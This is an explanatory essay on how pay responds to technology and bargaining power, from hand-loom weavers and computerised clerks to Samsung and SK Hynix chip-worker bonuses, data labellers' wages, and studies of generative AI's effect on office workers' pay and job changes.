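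The replacement cost in the wage formula can fall after pay rises. An employer who pays 20 for work that a machine could do for 30 has no reason to buy the machine, and an inventor has little reason to improve it. If a shortage of workers raises pay to 40, the employer has a reason to buy the machine and the inventor has a reason to improve it. The improved machine is still there after the shortage ends. Weavers gained from the boom for a quarter of a century, a large part of a working life, but people who entered the trade near the end of the boom got the low pay without having had the high pay first.

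### The petitions for a legal minimum wage

Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage. A minimum-wage bill for cotton weavers failed in the House of Commons in 1808, and in 1813 Parliament repealed the sixteenth-century law that had let magistrates set wages. Another bill for the hand-loom weavers failed in 1835.

The weavers had little else to bargain with. As Acemoglu and Johnson point out, fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law forbade workers to bargain as a group. By 1818 and 1819, anger about wages and Parliament's failure to respond had turned into a demand for the vote. In August 1819, the authorities used force to break up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, an event now known as the Peterloo Massacre.

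A minimum wage would probably have worked better in 1808 than in 1835. In 1808 weaving with a power loom cost about as much as employing a well-paid hand-loom weaver and more than employing a badly paid one, so employers had no cheaper machine to switch to. Some weavers would still have lost work, because manufacturers would have ordered less cloth at the higher price. By 1835 power looms wove 71% of the cloth, and a minimum above the cost of machine weaving would have sent much of the remaining work to the mills.

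David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the Commons in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* admitting that they could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though nobody has found a particular moment when he changed his view. His earlier optimism was reasonable. When machines took over spinning in Lancashire, weaving absorbed the people who had lost their work, and some economists concluded that this would happen every time. But weaving was a growing trade nearby that the spinners could learn easily. When machines took over weaving too, the weavers had nothing comparable to move to.

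### Clerks whose jobs lost different tasks

The power loom replaced a weaver's whole job. Computers usually replace only some of a job's tasks, and pay can then rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two kinds of American clerk whose routine work was an obvious candidate for computerization. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of inventory clerks rose by 175%, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average real pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour. The number of accounting clerks and bookkeepers fell by 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their pay rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17.

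Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left in each job. An inventory clerk in 1980 had to compute prices, compile inventories and check stock against specifications. Computers took over much of that work and left counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do. Accounting clerks lost the simpler parts of bookkeeping but kept the problems that take training to solve, such as working out why two sets of figures disagree.

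The explanation depends on two assumptions. The first is that workers must do every task in their occupation that machines don't do, so someone who can't do the hardest one can't have the job. The second is that people with more expertise can do simpler work, but not the other way round. Automating the hardest task therefore opens the job to more people.

Suppose the water technician's job consists of testing samples, which takes training, and reading gauges, which doesn't. As before, she earns 25 an hour, halfway between the 20 she could earn in her other job and the 30 a stand-in would cost. If a sensor takes over the testing, the employer can hire an untrained stand-in for 22, and her pay falls to 21, even though the water is as valuable as ever. If gauge reading is automated instead, she can spend the whole day testing. That makes a trained person's hour more valuable to every waterworks,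 and if competition among them raises the price of a stand-in to 40, her pay rises to 30.

Autor and Thompson say that removing simple tasks makes an occupation smaller because the remaining work demands more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify for it. In their formal model, though, the number of people in such an occupation stays the same, and the occupation shrinks only relative to those that have become easier to enter. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the accounting clerks, that each clerk now gets through so much more work that employers need fewer of them. They rule this out in the model by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly when its price falls.

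### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the idea on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure how much expertise a task takes. Experts tend to have special words for things that other people seldom discuss, so a rare word suggests expertise if it appears mostly in writing about one subject. For example, "elasticity" usually appears in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in writing about almost anything.

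They scored every task listed for 303 occupations in government handbooks from 1977 and 2018, then averaged the scores for each occupation. To identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new, they used a language model to help match tasks that the two handbooks worded differently.

The measure is crude but captures something employers pay for. In 2018 an occupation one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 36% more, twice the 1980 difference of 18%. Much of the link remains among occupations with similarly educated workers. Among managers, however, jobs with higher scores tend to pay less. Autor and Thompson attribute this to the descriptions of executives' jobs, which are full of vague, low-scoring phrases such as "prepare plans". In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides with the same title (Autor and Thompson, 2026), singing a cappella scores far higher than monitoring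 aircraft at an airport.

Occupations whose required expertise rose by one standard deviation saw their pay rise by about 18% more than others, but few changed nearly that much. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 2% higher pay and 5% lower employment. When an occupation's list of tasks grew by 10%, pay rose by about 3% and employment by 14%. More tasks therefore act like more demand for workers, while a change in required expertise acts like a change in the number of people who could do the job.

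These are correlations, and something else could be affecting both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore tried to predict the changes. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared after 1977 were routine, so they calculated how much expertise each occupation would have lost or gained if all its routine tasks had disappeared. Relative pay later fell in occupations where the routine tasks were the difficult part of the job, and rose by about as much where they were the easy part.

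Autor and Thompson found much weaker support for the prediction about employment. It holds clearly in this test only if they leave out four occupations that shrank dramatically (telephone operators, textile machine operators, lathe operators and office machine operators). They exclude these because the model assumes some work is always left for people, and machines and foreign competition left very little in these jobs. The exclusion is fair, but it means the model doesn't cover cases like the hand-loom weavers after 1820.

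Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so most of those differences have other causes. A job's average pay can also fall without anyone taking a cut, if the newcomers would have earned less in any job. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from a fall in what the job pays a given person, but could not do so with confidence. The 13% fall for inventory clerks may reflect both, and some of the 39% rise for accounting clerks may have come from the lowest-paid clerks leaving the occupation.

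### Taxi drivers after satellite navigation

Taxi drivers seem to be a clear example of the same process. They used to need detailed knowledge of local streets, which satellite navigation now gives to anyone with a phone. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers".

The second half of that is certainly right, but the figures in the lecture slides don't show that wages fell. They show pay rising a little more slowly than in other jobs:

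| Occupation | Change in employment, 1980–2018 | Change in real hourly pay, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | −32% | +39% |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

Most of the growth in driving came after 2000, when the number of drivers rose by about 149% in eighteen years. (The slides give 209%, but that is the difference between two percentage increases since 1980.) Drivers' real pay rose by about 4% over the same period, compared with 6% in other occupations, so they fell behind by only 2 or 3% even though their number more than doubled.

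Ride-hailing apps such as Uber are probably part of the reason. They made it easier to become a driver, and in many cities drivers didn't need a taxi licence, which would push pay down. They also made it easier to get a ride, which brought in more passengers and would push pay up. The figures compare only 2000 and 2018, so they can't separate the effect of the apps from that of navigation. But if the number of drivers more than doubled and their pay almost kept up with pay in other jobs, demand must have grown nearly as fast as supply.

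The supply of inventory clerks clearly grew faster than the demand for them. Compared with other occupations, their numbers grew by about 85% and their pay fell by about 27%. Some of the growth in their numbers came from a larger economy with more goods to keep track of, and the rest could be due to employers hiring more clerks because clerks had become cheaper. Employers would have had to hire about 2% more clerks for every 1% drop in relative pay, which is plausible. Hand-loom weavers were in much the same position from 1806 to 1820. Demand for cloth rose every year, but the number of people ready to weave it grew faster than the amount of work.

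## Two workforces behind the AI boom: memory-chip makers and data labellers

AI systems need memory chips, and the companies that train them pay many people to label data and judge answers. Demand for both kinds of work has soared, but pay has not always risen with it. Some of Samsung's memory-chip staff expect a bonus of about $400,000 for 2026. In late 2025, thousands of people who trained AI models through the recruiting company Mercor lost a project that paid $21 an hour and could join a similar one that paid $16.

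### Ten per cent of the profit at SK Hynix

The processors that run AI need very fast memory chips stacked beside them. Only three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Buyers badly want memory of any kind. Samsung reportedly planned to ask Apple for a 60% price increase but opened with 100% as a negotiating tactic, which Apple accepted immediately (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants*).

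In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its union to remove the cap on bonuses and share 10% of its annual operating profit among its staff for ten years. (Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, including wages, but before interest and tax.) The bonuses it paid in February 2026 averaged about 140 million won, or $95,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Every SK hynix employee could receive $477,000 bonuses this year* (2026). If the company makes an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026, as analysts forecast in the spring, about 35,000 employees will share 25 trillion, or 714 million won each. By August, Reuters' *SK Hynix and South Korean union hold talks over bonus pay* (2026) put the likely average at 779 million won, about $547,000.

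Ten per cent is close to the average share that Jäger and colleagues found for ordinary firms. The bonuses are huge because SK Hynix expects to make nearly $5 million in profit per employee.

### What Samsung's chip workers won

Samsung capped bonuses at half a year's salary, and in 2024 it paid none because its chip business lost money the year before. Its workers could now compare their bonuses with those at SK Hynix. The union that led the dispute grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, in a domestic workforce of 130,000, as JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports. The union asked for 15% of operating profit, with no cap, and threatened to strike for 18 days from 21 May.

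The two sides reached a deal the evening before the strike, after the labour minister stepped in to mediate. A week later, 74% of those voting approved it. According to *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (Jin and Kim, 2026), Samsung will put 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit into a special bonus, paid in shares, on top of the regular cash bonus. Employees can sell a third of the shares at once, a third after one year and the rest after two.

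The agreement runs from 2026 to 2035, but Samsung pays the special bonus only if annual operating profit exceeds 200 trillion won in the first three years and 100 trillion after that. Before 2026, the whole company had never made more than 58.9 trillion in a year, so workers would get no special bonus in a year that was merely good by past standards.

The whole division shares 40% of the money, and the other 60% goes to individual business units according to their results (Financial News, *Samsung Electronics to Pay Semiconductor Special Bonuses for 10 Years*, 2026). The table uses staff numbers from Asia Business Daily's *Up to 600 Million Won for Semiconductors* (2026) and assumes a profit of 300 trillion won, which makes the pool 31.5 trillion won. The last row is a separate grant of shares.

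| Group at Samsung | Staff | Special bonus or share grant, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 28,000 | 547 million won ($365,000) |
| Shared functions, such as personnel and accounting | 30,000 | 431 million won ($288,000) |
| Loss-making chip units | 20,000 | 162 million won ($108,000) |
| Consumer electronics | about 50,000 | 6 million won ($4,000) |

Including the regular bonus, a memory employee on a salary of 100 million won gets about 600 million won ($400,000). The special bonus averages 404 million won across the chip division. Estimates of the average including the regular bonus range from about $340,000 (Bloomberg, cited in Tom's Hardware, *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus*) to $370,000 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*).

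Loss-making units do well in the first year because Samsung agreed to delay a penalty. From 2027 they get only 60% of the common payment, which would be 97 million won at the same level of profit.

### Why Samsung agreed

A single resignation hardly matters to a company of Samsung's size. The union's chairman said about 200 employees had left for SK Hynix in four months, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the chip division. A strike is different because everyone withdraws at once, like the four water technicians in the earlier example. A one-day walkout in April cut output during the affected shift by 18% in memory and by 58% in the foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs.

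Estimates of what the full strike would have cost vary widely. Newsday (2026) reported that the union claimed more than 1 trillion won a day. Gioino cites industry estimates of 30 to 100 trillion won in total, and a JPMorgan forecast of just over 4 trillion won in lost revenue. *Samsung workers approve pay deal but management still has trying times ahead* (Jin, 2026) puts the number of strikers at 48,000. Even on JPMorgan's figure, each striker would have cost Samsung about 4.6 million won in revenue per day of the strike, more than ten times the average Samsung employee's daily pay.

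Samsung couldn't have trained 48,000 replacements in 18 days, and most people who already knew the work had jobs at Samsung or one of its few competitors. The threat was also costly before anyone stopped work. Samsung had begun to put fewer wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, into production, because halting midway ruins the unfinished ones at a cost of $20,000 each.

But the cost of one strike doesn't fully explain the deal. The special bonus will cost about 31.5 trillion won in its first year alone, far more than the revenue JPMorgan expected Samsung to lose and well above the 18 trillion implied by the union's claim. Only the industry estimates of the strike's cost are that high. Samsung may also have feared further strikes or losing customers for good, and the government was pressing for a settlement because the company accounts for about a quarter of the country's exports.

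Samsung's earlier offer suggests another reason. Before the deadline, management had offered about 13% of operating profit for 2026, while the final deal comes to 11.5–12%, including the regular bonus. If those percentages refer to the same profits, the union accepted slightly less for 2026 than Samsung had offered. But management had refused to commit itself for later years, so the strike threat probably did more to secure the bonus for those years than to increase its size.

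Competition from SK Hynix is the most likely reason the first offer was so high. Samsung's union said SK Hynix's bonuses the year before were more than three times as large. That alternative counts under the outside option principle because some Samsung workers were already taking it. The deal brings memory staff fairly close to the 700 million won or more that SK Hynix employees expected. Financial News' *"Bonus Package That Surpasses Hynix's" Reflects Sense of Crisis* (2026) also describes the deal as an attempt to keep staff from leaving, partly through waiting periods on the shares.

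The split between units only partly fits this explanation. Memory staff could most easily move to SK Hynix and got the most, but they also worked in the unit that made the money. Accountants and personnel staff got far more than foundry engineers, though Samsung could probably replace an accountant more easily. That looks like a compromise over how to share the money within the division, which the wage formula doesn't cover.

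The consumer-electronics staff had little leverage of either kind. SK Hynix doesn't make phones or washing machines, and a stoppage in their factories wouldn't halt a memory line. A smaller union representing them had left the joint negotiating team over disagreements and later went to court to block the deal. By September the largest union had shrunk to about 53,300 members and was preparing to vote on restricting membership to chip staff, according to *잘 나가는 반도체, 9월 노사 분수령…삼성은 노조 재편·하이닉스는 재투표* (권, 2026). Chip workers who think profit belongs to the unit that earned it have little reason to share it with staff who don't make a strike more threatening.

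Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, points to Korean job protection instead. In The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), he calls the deals almost "a free option" for workers, who are hard to dismiss in a downturn and now share the profits of a boom. Job protection probably made it safer to confront the company. But Samsung's workers had the same protection in 2024, when they got no bonus, so job protection alone can't explain the change.

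The gains may not last the full ten years. In September 2026, one year into its ten-year promise, SK Hynix persuaded its production workers to take half their bonuses in shares instead of cash. Only 57% voted for the change, and Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, reports that some workers had founded a new union in protest. Shareholders have sued the chief executive, arguing that the company needs their approval to pay such bonuses. President Lee Jae Myung has said that sharing out a percentage of operating profit is not a proper subject for a labour dispute, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK '영업이익 n% 성과급' 논란…"노동관계법 손질 필요"*. If that view becomes law, unions may no longer be able to strike over these bonuses.

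### The workers in blue suits

In the clean rooms of Samsung's Korean chip plants, the company's own employees wear white protective suits and subcontractors' workers wear blue ones. In its official filing for 2026, Samsung reported 36,355 workers employed by other firms, and SK Hynix reported 17,472, which was 3.6 times its 2014 figure (최, 2026, *브레이크 없는 반도체 산업 외주화…불법파견 의혹에도 소송 '무풍지대'*). Internal company figures for Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant showed about 23,000 subcontracted workers based on site and 16,000 direct employees.

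Samsung's subcontracted workers received extra bonuses of 500,000 to 1.25 million won (about $330 to $830), according to 최 and 손 (2026), in *K-반도체 호황이 외면한 하청 노동자를 만나다*. A memory employee's special bonus would be more than 400 times the upper figure. Samsung has promised a fund of 5 trillion won over five years, but The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026) notes that the fund must also pay for training and help for disadvantaged people.

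Some of these workers maintain the machines. They clean off chemical residue and replace parts before they fail, which prevents faults that could ruin expensive wafers. Samsung's own employees did this work until the company began to outsource it around 2000. 손 (2026), in *"가끔 내가 '무인 편의점 알바인가' 해요" 반도체 장비 '파수꾼' 비정규직 PM*, interviewed one maintenance engineer who, after nearly 20 years, earns about 3.4 million won a month (roughly $2,300), including 400,000 won for night shifts. Another engineer, with less than five years' experience, earns about the same. Their pay rises at the same rate as the legal minimum wage.

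These engineers don't seem easy to replace. The second engineer's employer lost a quarter of its maintenance staff in 2025, and he thinks the job needs one and a half times as many people. Such a shortage should raise pay, as it did for the hand-loom weavers.

Outsourcing probably explains why it hasn't. A maintenance engineer is worth no more to a subcontractor than the fee Samsung pays for the work, however many wafers the engineer saves. The contracts run for one year, and a subcontractor that asks for more can lose its place to another firm. The workers often stay on under the new firm. The first engineer has spent more than ten years watching the company's name and boss change while the same people did the same work in the same place. Samsung can therefore replace the employer without replacing the workers, which gives it a strong position when it negotiates the fee.

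If the blue-suited workers at Pyeongtaek all stopped work together, the plant would be in serious trouble. But they work for many different firms, and those who join a union could lose their jobs when the annual contract comes up for renewal. A law in force since March 2026 lets subcontractors' unions bargain directly with the main company. The Korea Times' *Labor unrest threatens to drag on Korea's manufacturing growth momentum* (2026) describes a protest by SK Hynix's subcontracted workers that spring.

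Workers can also sue for recognition as the main company's employees. After workers won a series of such cases against the carmaker Hyundai Motor, the number of people working there for other firms fell from 11,066 in 2014 to 4,669 in 2026. But such a case can take ten years, and someone on a one-year contract may not be able to wait that long.

### People who teach AI models

Data labelling covers several jobs. Some labellers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs or flag violent passages, so that a model can learn to recognise them. Raters choose the better of two chatbot answers, and developers then train the model to give answers like the ones raters prefer. Specialists write difficult questions in their own field, with good answers and instructions for marking.

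A 2023 investigation by Time magazine found that some labellers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the legal minimum wage there was about $1.20. Their work included reading graphic descriptions of violence and abuse. Time reported that OpenAI paid Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed them, $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered managers, quality checks and other costs. Still, the work was evidently worth at least $12.50 an hour to OpenAI, and the labellers' pay was much closer to what they could have earned elsewhere in Nairobi.

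The ceiling on labellers' pay was low because many people could do the job after brief training, and a company that lost its labellers in Nairobi could find others in Manila or Bogotá. Developers also often have several people label the same item and take the majority view, so one missing labeller makes little difference. An extra hour of labelling adds little value, even though the labels as a whole are very valuable.

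Unpleasant work should pay more if people have other choices, because fewer of them will want to do it. Kenyan content moderators, who do similar work for social media, sued Meta and Sama in 2023 and described diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. Their low pay suggests that they had few better choices or didn't know how bad the work would be when they accepted it.

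Pay is higher in the United States, but general raters there have had trouble keeping it. In September 2025 Wired reported on people who rated AI answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. Raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through staffing agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work, much like the white and blue suits at Samsung. GlobalLogic had recently dismissed more than 200 raters during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of them believed they had been training an automatic rater to replace them, which would lower the ceiling on pay for everyone still doing the work.

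Mercor's cut came two months later. According to news reports at the time, the company ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people had earned $21 an hour, then invited them to join a nearly identical one at $16. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, then $16.50, but Mercor treats its workers as independent contractors, whom minimum-wage laws generally don't cover. A buyer can make an offer like this only if it expects enough people to have nothing better. The raters worked from home and mostly didn't know one another, so refusing together would have been very hard.

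Mercor pays specialists much more. In October 2025 the company said it paid an average of over $85 an hour, and some doctors, lawyers and bankers could earn up to $200. Demand for specialists was also growing. A month earlier xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dismissed about 500 general labellers and announced plans to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

Specialists can earn high rates without taking a large share of the surplus. Suppose a lawyer can earn 100 an hour from her clients, and another equally good lawyer would do the AI work for 102. If she and the AI company split the difference, she gets 101. A general rater whose other job pays 15, and whose replacement would cost 17, gets 16 on the same split. Both earn 1 more than they could elsewhere. The lawyer is paid about six times as much because the AI company has to compete with clients who already pay her well.

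Specialists also can't count on much work. Mercor said in the same month that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that is about 17,600 hours of work a day, or roughly 35 minutes per contractor. On those figures, the average contractor would earn about $18,000 a year. Many of them presumably have another job, which also lets them turn down low offers.

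### Prices, skill, profits and the number of buyers

Kenyan labellers earn less than American ones partly because prices are lower in Kenya, where two dollars buys roughly what six would in the United States. But their reservation wage stays low because other local jobs pay little, which goes together with low prices. Price differences also can't explain why general raters and lawyers in the same country earn such different rates, or why the white and blue suits do.

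Skill accounts for much of the pay gap between general raters and specialists, because it gives specialists better alternatives and makes them harder to replace. Skill explains less at Samsung. A highly skilled engineer who has maintained chip-making machines for nearly 20 years got a tiny fraction of what an accountant on Samsung's own payroll will get.

The employer's profits clearly matter, since Samsung's chip workers got no bonus in 2024. But the subcontracted workers helped make the same record profits and got almost none of them, while direct employees in loss-making chip units will get $108,000 each. Profits limit how much there is to share, and bargaining power strongly affects who gets it.

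Unions are harder to separate from leverage because workers use them to organise stopping work together. Having a union isn't enough, as the consumer-electronics staff discovered, and it may not always be necessary. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also pays profit-related bonuses, but its board decides on them without bargaining with a union. Fear of losing staff may be enough to make a company share profits, though it could also do so to get more effort from the staff it has.

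The small number of buyers is probably part of the problem for labellers. A handful of large companies pay for most data labelling, and economists have long argued that employers with few competitors can hold wages below what workers add to output. Yet memory-chip workers in South Korea have only two big employers, and their pay rose steeply after one offered much more, probably because both needed the same scarce workers. A second data company in Nairobi would raise labellers' pay much less as long as both companies could hire all the people they wanted at $2 an hour.

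## Office workers since ChatGPT: pay and the chance to leave

Generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since then, American office workers whose tasks it can do or speed up have fallen behind others in pay. Employers don't seem to have cut the number of these jobs overall, but these workers have become much less likely to move to another employer.

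### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which uses two sets of data on industries such as finance, information and professional services. A government survey gives median pay and employment in 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025. The company Revelio compiles a much larger database from online CVs and professional profiles, which runs to June 2026 and shows when people change jobs. Revelio also collects advertised pay, and estimates starting pay from sources including job advertisements, visa applications and what people say they earn.

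The researchers measured exposure to AI with an existing index of the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. The index runs from zero to one, and most people in the survey work in occupations that score around 0.55. A high score means that a firm could use AI, not that it does. Unlike actual use, though, the score can't change in response to pay, which makes it a fairer basis for comparison.

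They then looked at whether pay in more and less exposed jobs, which had moved together before ChatGPT, diverged afterwards. In the survey they compared occupations in the same industry and year. In the Revelio data they compared jobs at the same firm in the same year, so a firm freezing everyone's pay when interest rates rose, for example, wouldn't affect the result. They also allowed for how well each job suits remote work, since the pandemic changed jobs that can be done remotely too.

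The table shows the gap that opened between jobs at the 10th percentile of exposure (less exposed than about 90% of the sample) and jobs at the 90th percentile.

| Measure | Period | Highly exposed jobs compared with little exposed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay | 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Pay in job advertisements | 2026 | 8.7% lower |
| Starting pay | 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| Employment | 2023–2025 | no detectable difference |
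| Workers moving straight to another job each year | 2023–2026 | 2.8 percentage points fewer |

Starting pay probably fell further because it adjusts faster. The survey covers everyone in an occupation, and most of them agreed on their pay some time ago. The survey gap was larger in 2024, at 6.7%, while the gap in starting pay has kept growing.

By 2026 the gap in starting pay was largest for junior positions, at 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and 1.8% for senior ones. The senior figure could easily be due to chance. "Junior" here refers to rank, not age, and junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties. All three figures are smaller than the 10.8% for new positions as a whole, so some of that larger drop may come from firms shifting their hiring toward junior positions rather than paying less for any given position.

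People who list AI skills on their profiles start on salaries 8 or 9% higher than otherwise similar colleagues. But starting pay fell in jobs where listing these skills became more common. That would make sense if AI skills help an applicant stand out only while few others have them.

None of these figures measures the overall level of wages. A gap of about 5% would appear if pay fell by 5% in exposed jobs and stayed the same elsewhere, or if it rose by 1% in exposed jobs and by 6% elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out any effect AI had on both groups. If office workers who can't find a job start applying for less exposed ones, pay may fall there as well, and the gap will understate the loss in pay.

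The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. In the survey, the researchers gave extra weight to jobs whose exposure was unusual for their type, and without those weights the average gap since 2023 shrinks from 4.6% to about 1.3%. The industries in the sample also employ cleaners and security guards, who do little that a language model could help with. Low-paid workers like these got unusually large raises in America after the pandemic, which might explain part of the gap.

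A stricter test counts against that explanation. Many occupations contain several specialities, some more exposed to AI than others, and the mix differs between firms and cities. When the researchers compared workers only within the same occupation, pay still fell more where the mix was more exposed.

### Fewer people leave

Before ChatGPT, about one worker in ten in the Revelio data moved straight to another job in a given year. The drop of 2.8 percentage points is more than a quarter of that rate. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to drop out of work for a long time. They mostly stayed in their jobs, at every rank and age, including senior staff whose pay hardly changed.

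People often get a raise by changing employer, so staying can mean missing out on higher pay. The German studies of job alternatives suggested that the chance to leave also affects what an employer pays those who stay.

Azar and colleagues also estimated the separation elasticity, which measures how strongly quitting responds to pay. Their average of about −2.3 means that a firm that pays 1% more loses about 2.3% fewer people. If 16 in every 100 would normally leave in a year, paying 10% more would keep three or four of them. (A firm may raise pay because people are already leaving, so the researchers predicted its pay in one group of occupations from how well it paid in others.)

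For the most exposed fifth of workers, the elasticity went from about −5.2 before ChatGPT to −2.9 afterwards. An employer who underpaid these workers by 1% used to lose about 5% more of them and now loses about 3% more. A drop like this is the usual sign that employers have gained power over wages.

A standard formula converts these elasticities into the gap between what workers earn and what they add to the firm's revenue. For every 100 they earned, the most exposed workers added about 110 before ChatGPT and 117 afterwards, while the least exposed added about 127 before and 137 afterwards. The researchers stress that the gap grew by 75% for the most exposed workers and 38% for the least exposed.

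But the gap started out small for the most exposed workers. On these numbers, if what each worker adds had stayed the same, pay would have fallen by about 6% for the most exposed and 7% for the least exposed. Employers' greater power may therefore have held down pay in both groups, but on this calculation it doesn't explain why one group's pay fell behind the other's. Weaker demand for the tasks that AI can do probably explains more of that difference. The researchers treat the calculation as an illustration, and say their estimates can't separate weaker demand from other reasons why workers' alternatives got worse.

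Quitting became less responsive to pay at every level of exposure to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause. The period before ChatGPT includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when Americans quit in record numbers. The quit rate had fallen back to about its mid-2010s level by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026).

### When the threat is enough

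As with the power loom, the option of using a machine can hold down pay before many employers use it, or even if none ever do. If an AI system could do the water technician's work for 24 an hour and her other job still paid 20, splitting the difference would give her 22 instead of 25. Under the outside option principle, her pay would fall by twice as much, from 30 to 24.

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built the threat of automation into a model of hiring. A firm advertises a job and bargains over pay with an applicant. If they don't agree, the job stays empty, and the firm can pay a one-off cost to automate it. That option makes an empty job worth more to the firm, so the firm can hold out for lower pay.

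The threat of automation matters most in a boom. Workers are then scarce and would normally get large raises, but automation is also more profitable, which limits what they can ask for. The option to automate also encourages firms to advertise more jobs, because a job they can't fill may still make money if they automate it. In the model, employment can therefore grow while wages lag behind.

Fear of being replaced can also hold workers back, whether or not the threat is real. Axios suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people could scare workers out of asking for more money or changing jobs. Phil Camporeale, a strategist at JPMorgan, told Axios that workers in exposed fields such as software and call centres are "more desperate in a way to keep their jobs". This is only one strategist's impression, but fear could explain why people stay put even if other employers want them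 as much as ever. Job histories can't show whether someone got no offers or was too worried to look.

### When good-enough work gets easier

AI could also lower pay by making it harder to reward careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, consider employers who can see whether a result is good but often can't see how careful the worker was. Careless work often turns out fine too, so an employer who wants care has to pay enough for good results that the worker doesn't want to risk a bad one. They call this a good job, and it can pay more than the worker would have accepted. In a bad job, the employer settles for minimal effort and pays just enough to fill the position.

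The central assumption is that AI makes minimal-effort work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Studies of writing and customer support provide some evidence for this, because AI helped the weaker performers most.

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to the firm. Careful work always produces one, and careless work does so 80% of the time. The worker's effort is equivalent to losing 15 if she is careful and 10 if she isn't, and her outside option is worth 5. To make care worthwhile for her, a firm that pays only for good results has to pay the difference in effort, 5, divided by the 20% chance that careless work fails, which is 25. If AI reduces the effort to 14 for careful work and 5 for careless work, the difference rises to 9 and the firm has to pay 45.

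| Job | Average pay | Worker's gain after effort | Average output | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good job before AI | 25 | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| Bad job before AI | 15 | 5 | 80 | 65 |
| Good job with AI | 45 | 31 | 100 | 55 |
| Bad job with AI | 10 | 5 | 80 | 70 |

The firm makes more from the good job before AI but more from the bad job with AI, so it switches, and average pay drops from 25 to 10. Although the work has become easier, the worker gains half as much as before, and the firm makes 70 instead of 75.

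The firm might prefer that nobody had the tool, but a worker who can start using it on her own will, because on her old pay of 25, careless work with AI leaves her with 15, compared with 10 for careful work without it.

A better outside option can lead the firm to keep offering the good job. If the worker's alternative were worth more than 20, the firm would have to pay so much to fill even the bad job that it would rather pay 45 for careful work. Fahn and colleagues also model how workers' alternatives depend on what other firms do. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer positions, workers' alternatives get worse, and still more firms switch to bad jobs. Employment may also fall.

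A firm could also use AI to check the work. If it could see who was careful, it could pay 19, enough to cover the worker's effort of 14 and her alternative of 5, and make a profit of 81. She would still work carefully but would lose her premium.

The pay data are consistent with both this model and the threat of automation, since either can lower pay while employment stays steady. Telling the two apart would require data on whether the work itself has become narrower and less careful, which Azar and colleagues did not have.

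### Conflicting evidence

The investment firm Apollo (2026) found a similar pattern using records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Wages in highly exposed occupations fell 6.7% behind others after 2023, with no significant change in employment. The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no gap in the highest-paid quarter, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*.

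Apollo's analysis covers 321 occupations, but reportedly only 11 of them count as highly exposed. That would leave about three in each quarter of the pay range, so a few unusual years in a single occupation could account for much of the 10.7%. The analysis therefore adds only a little support to the larger study.

Payroll records suggest a different pattern for young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Early research on these records found much clearer effects on young people's employment than on their pay, whereas Azar and colleagues found the opposite for workers as a whole.

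Both results could come from the same drop in demand. A firm that needs fewer beginners can hire fewer of them or offer them less. If it hires fewer, the average pay of the remaining staff may rise because beginners earn the least, and that could hide a fall in new recruits' pay. The pay cuts for junior workers over 40 are harder to explain this way, since they suggest rank matters more than age.

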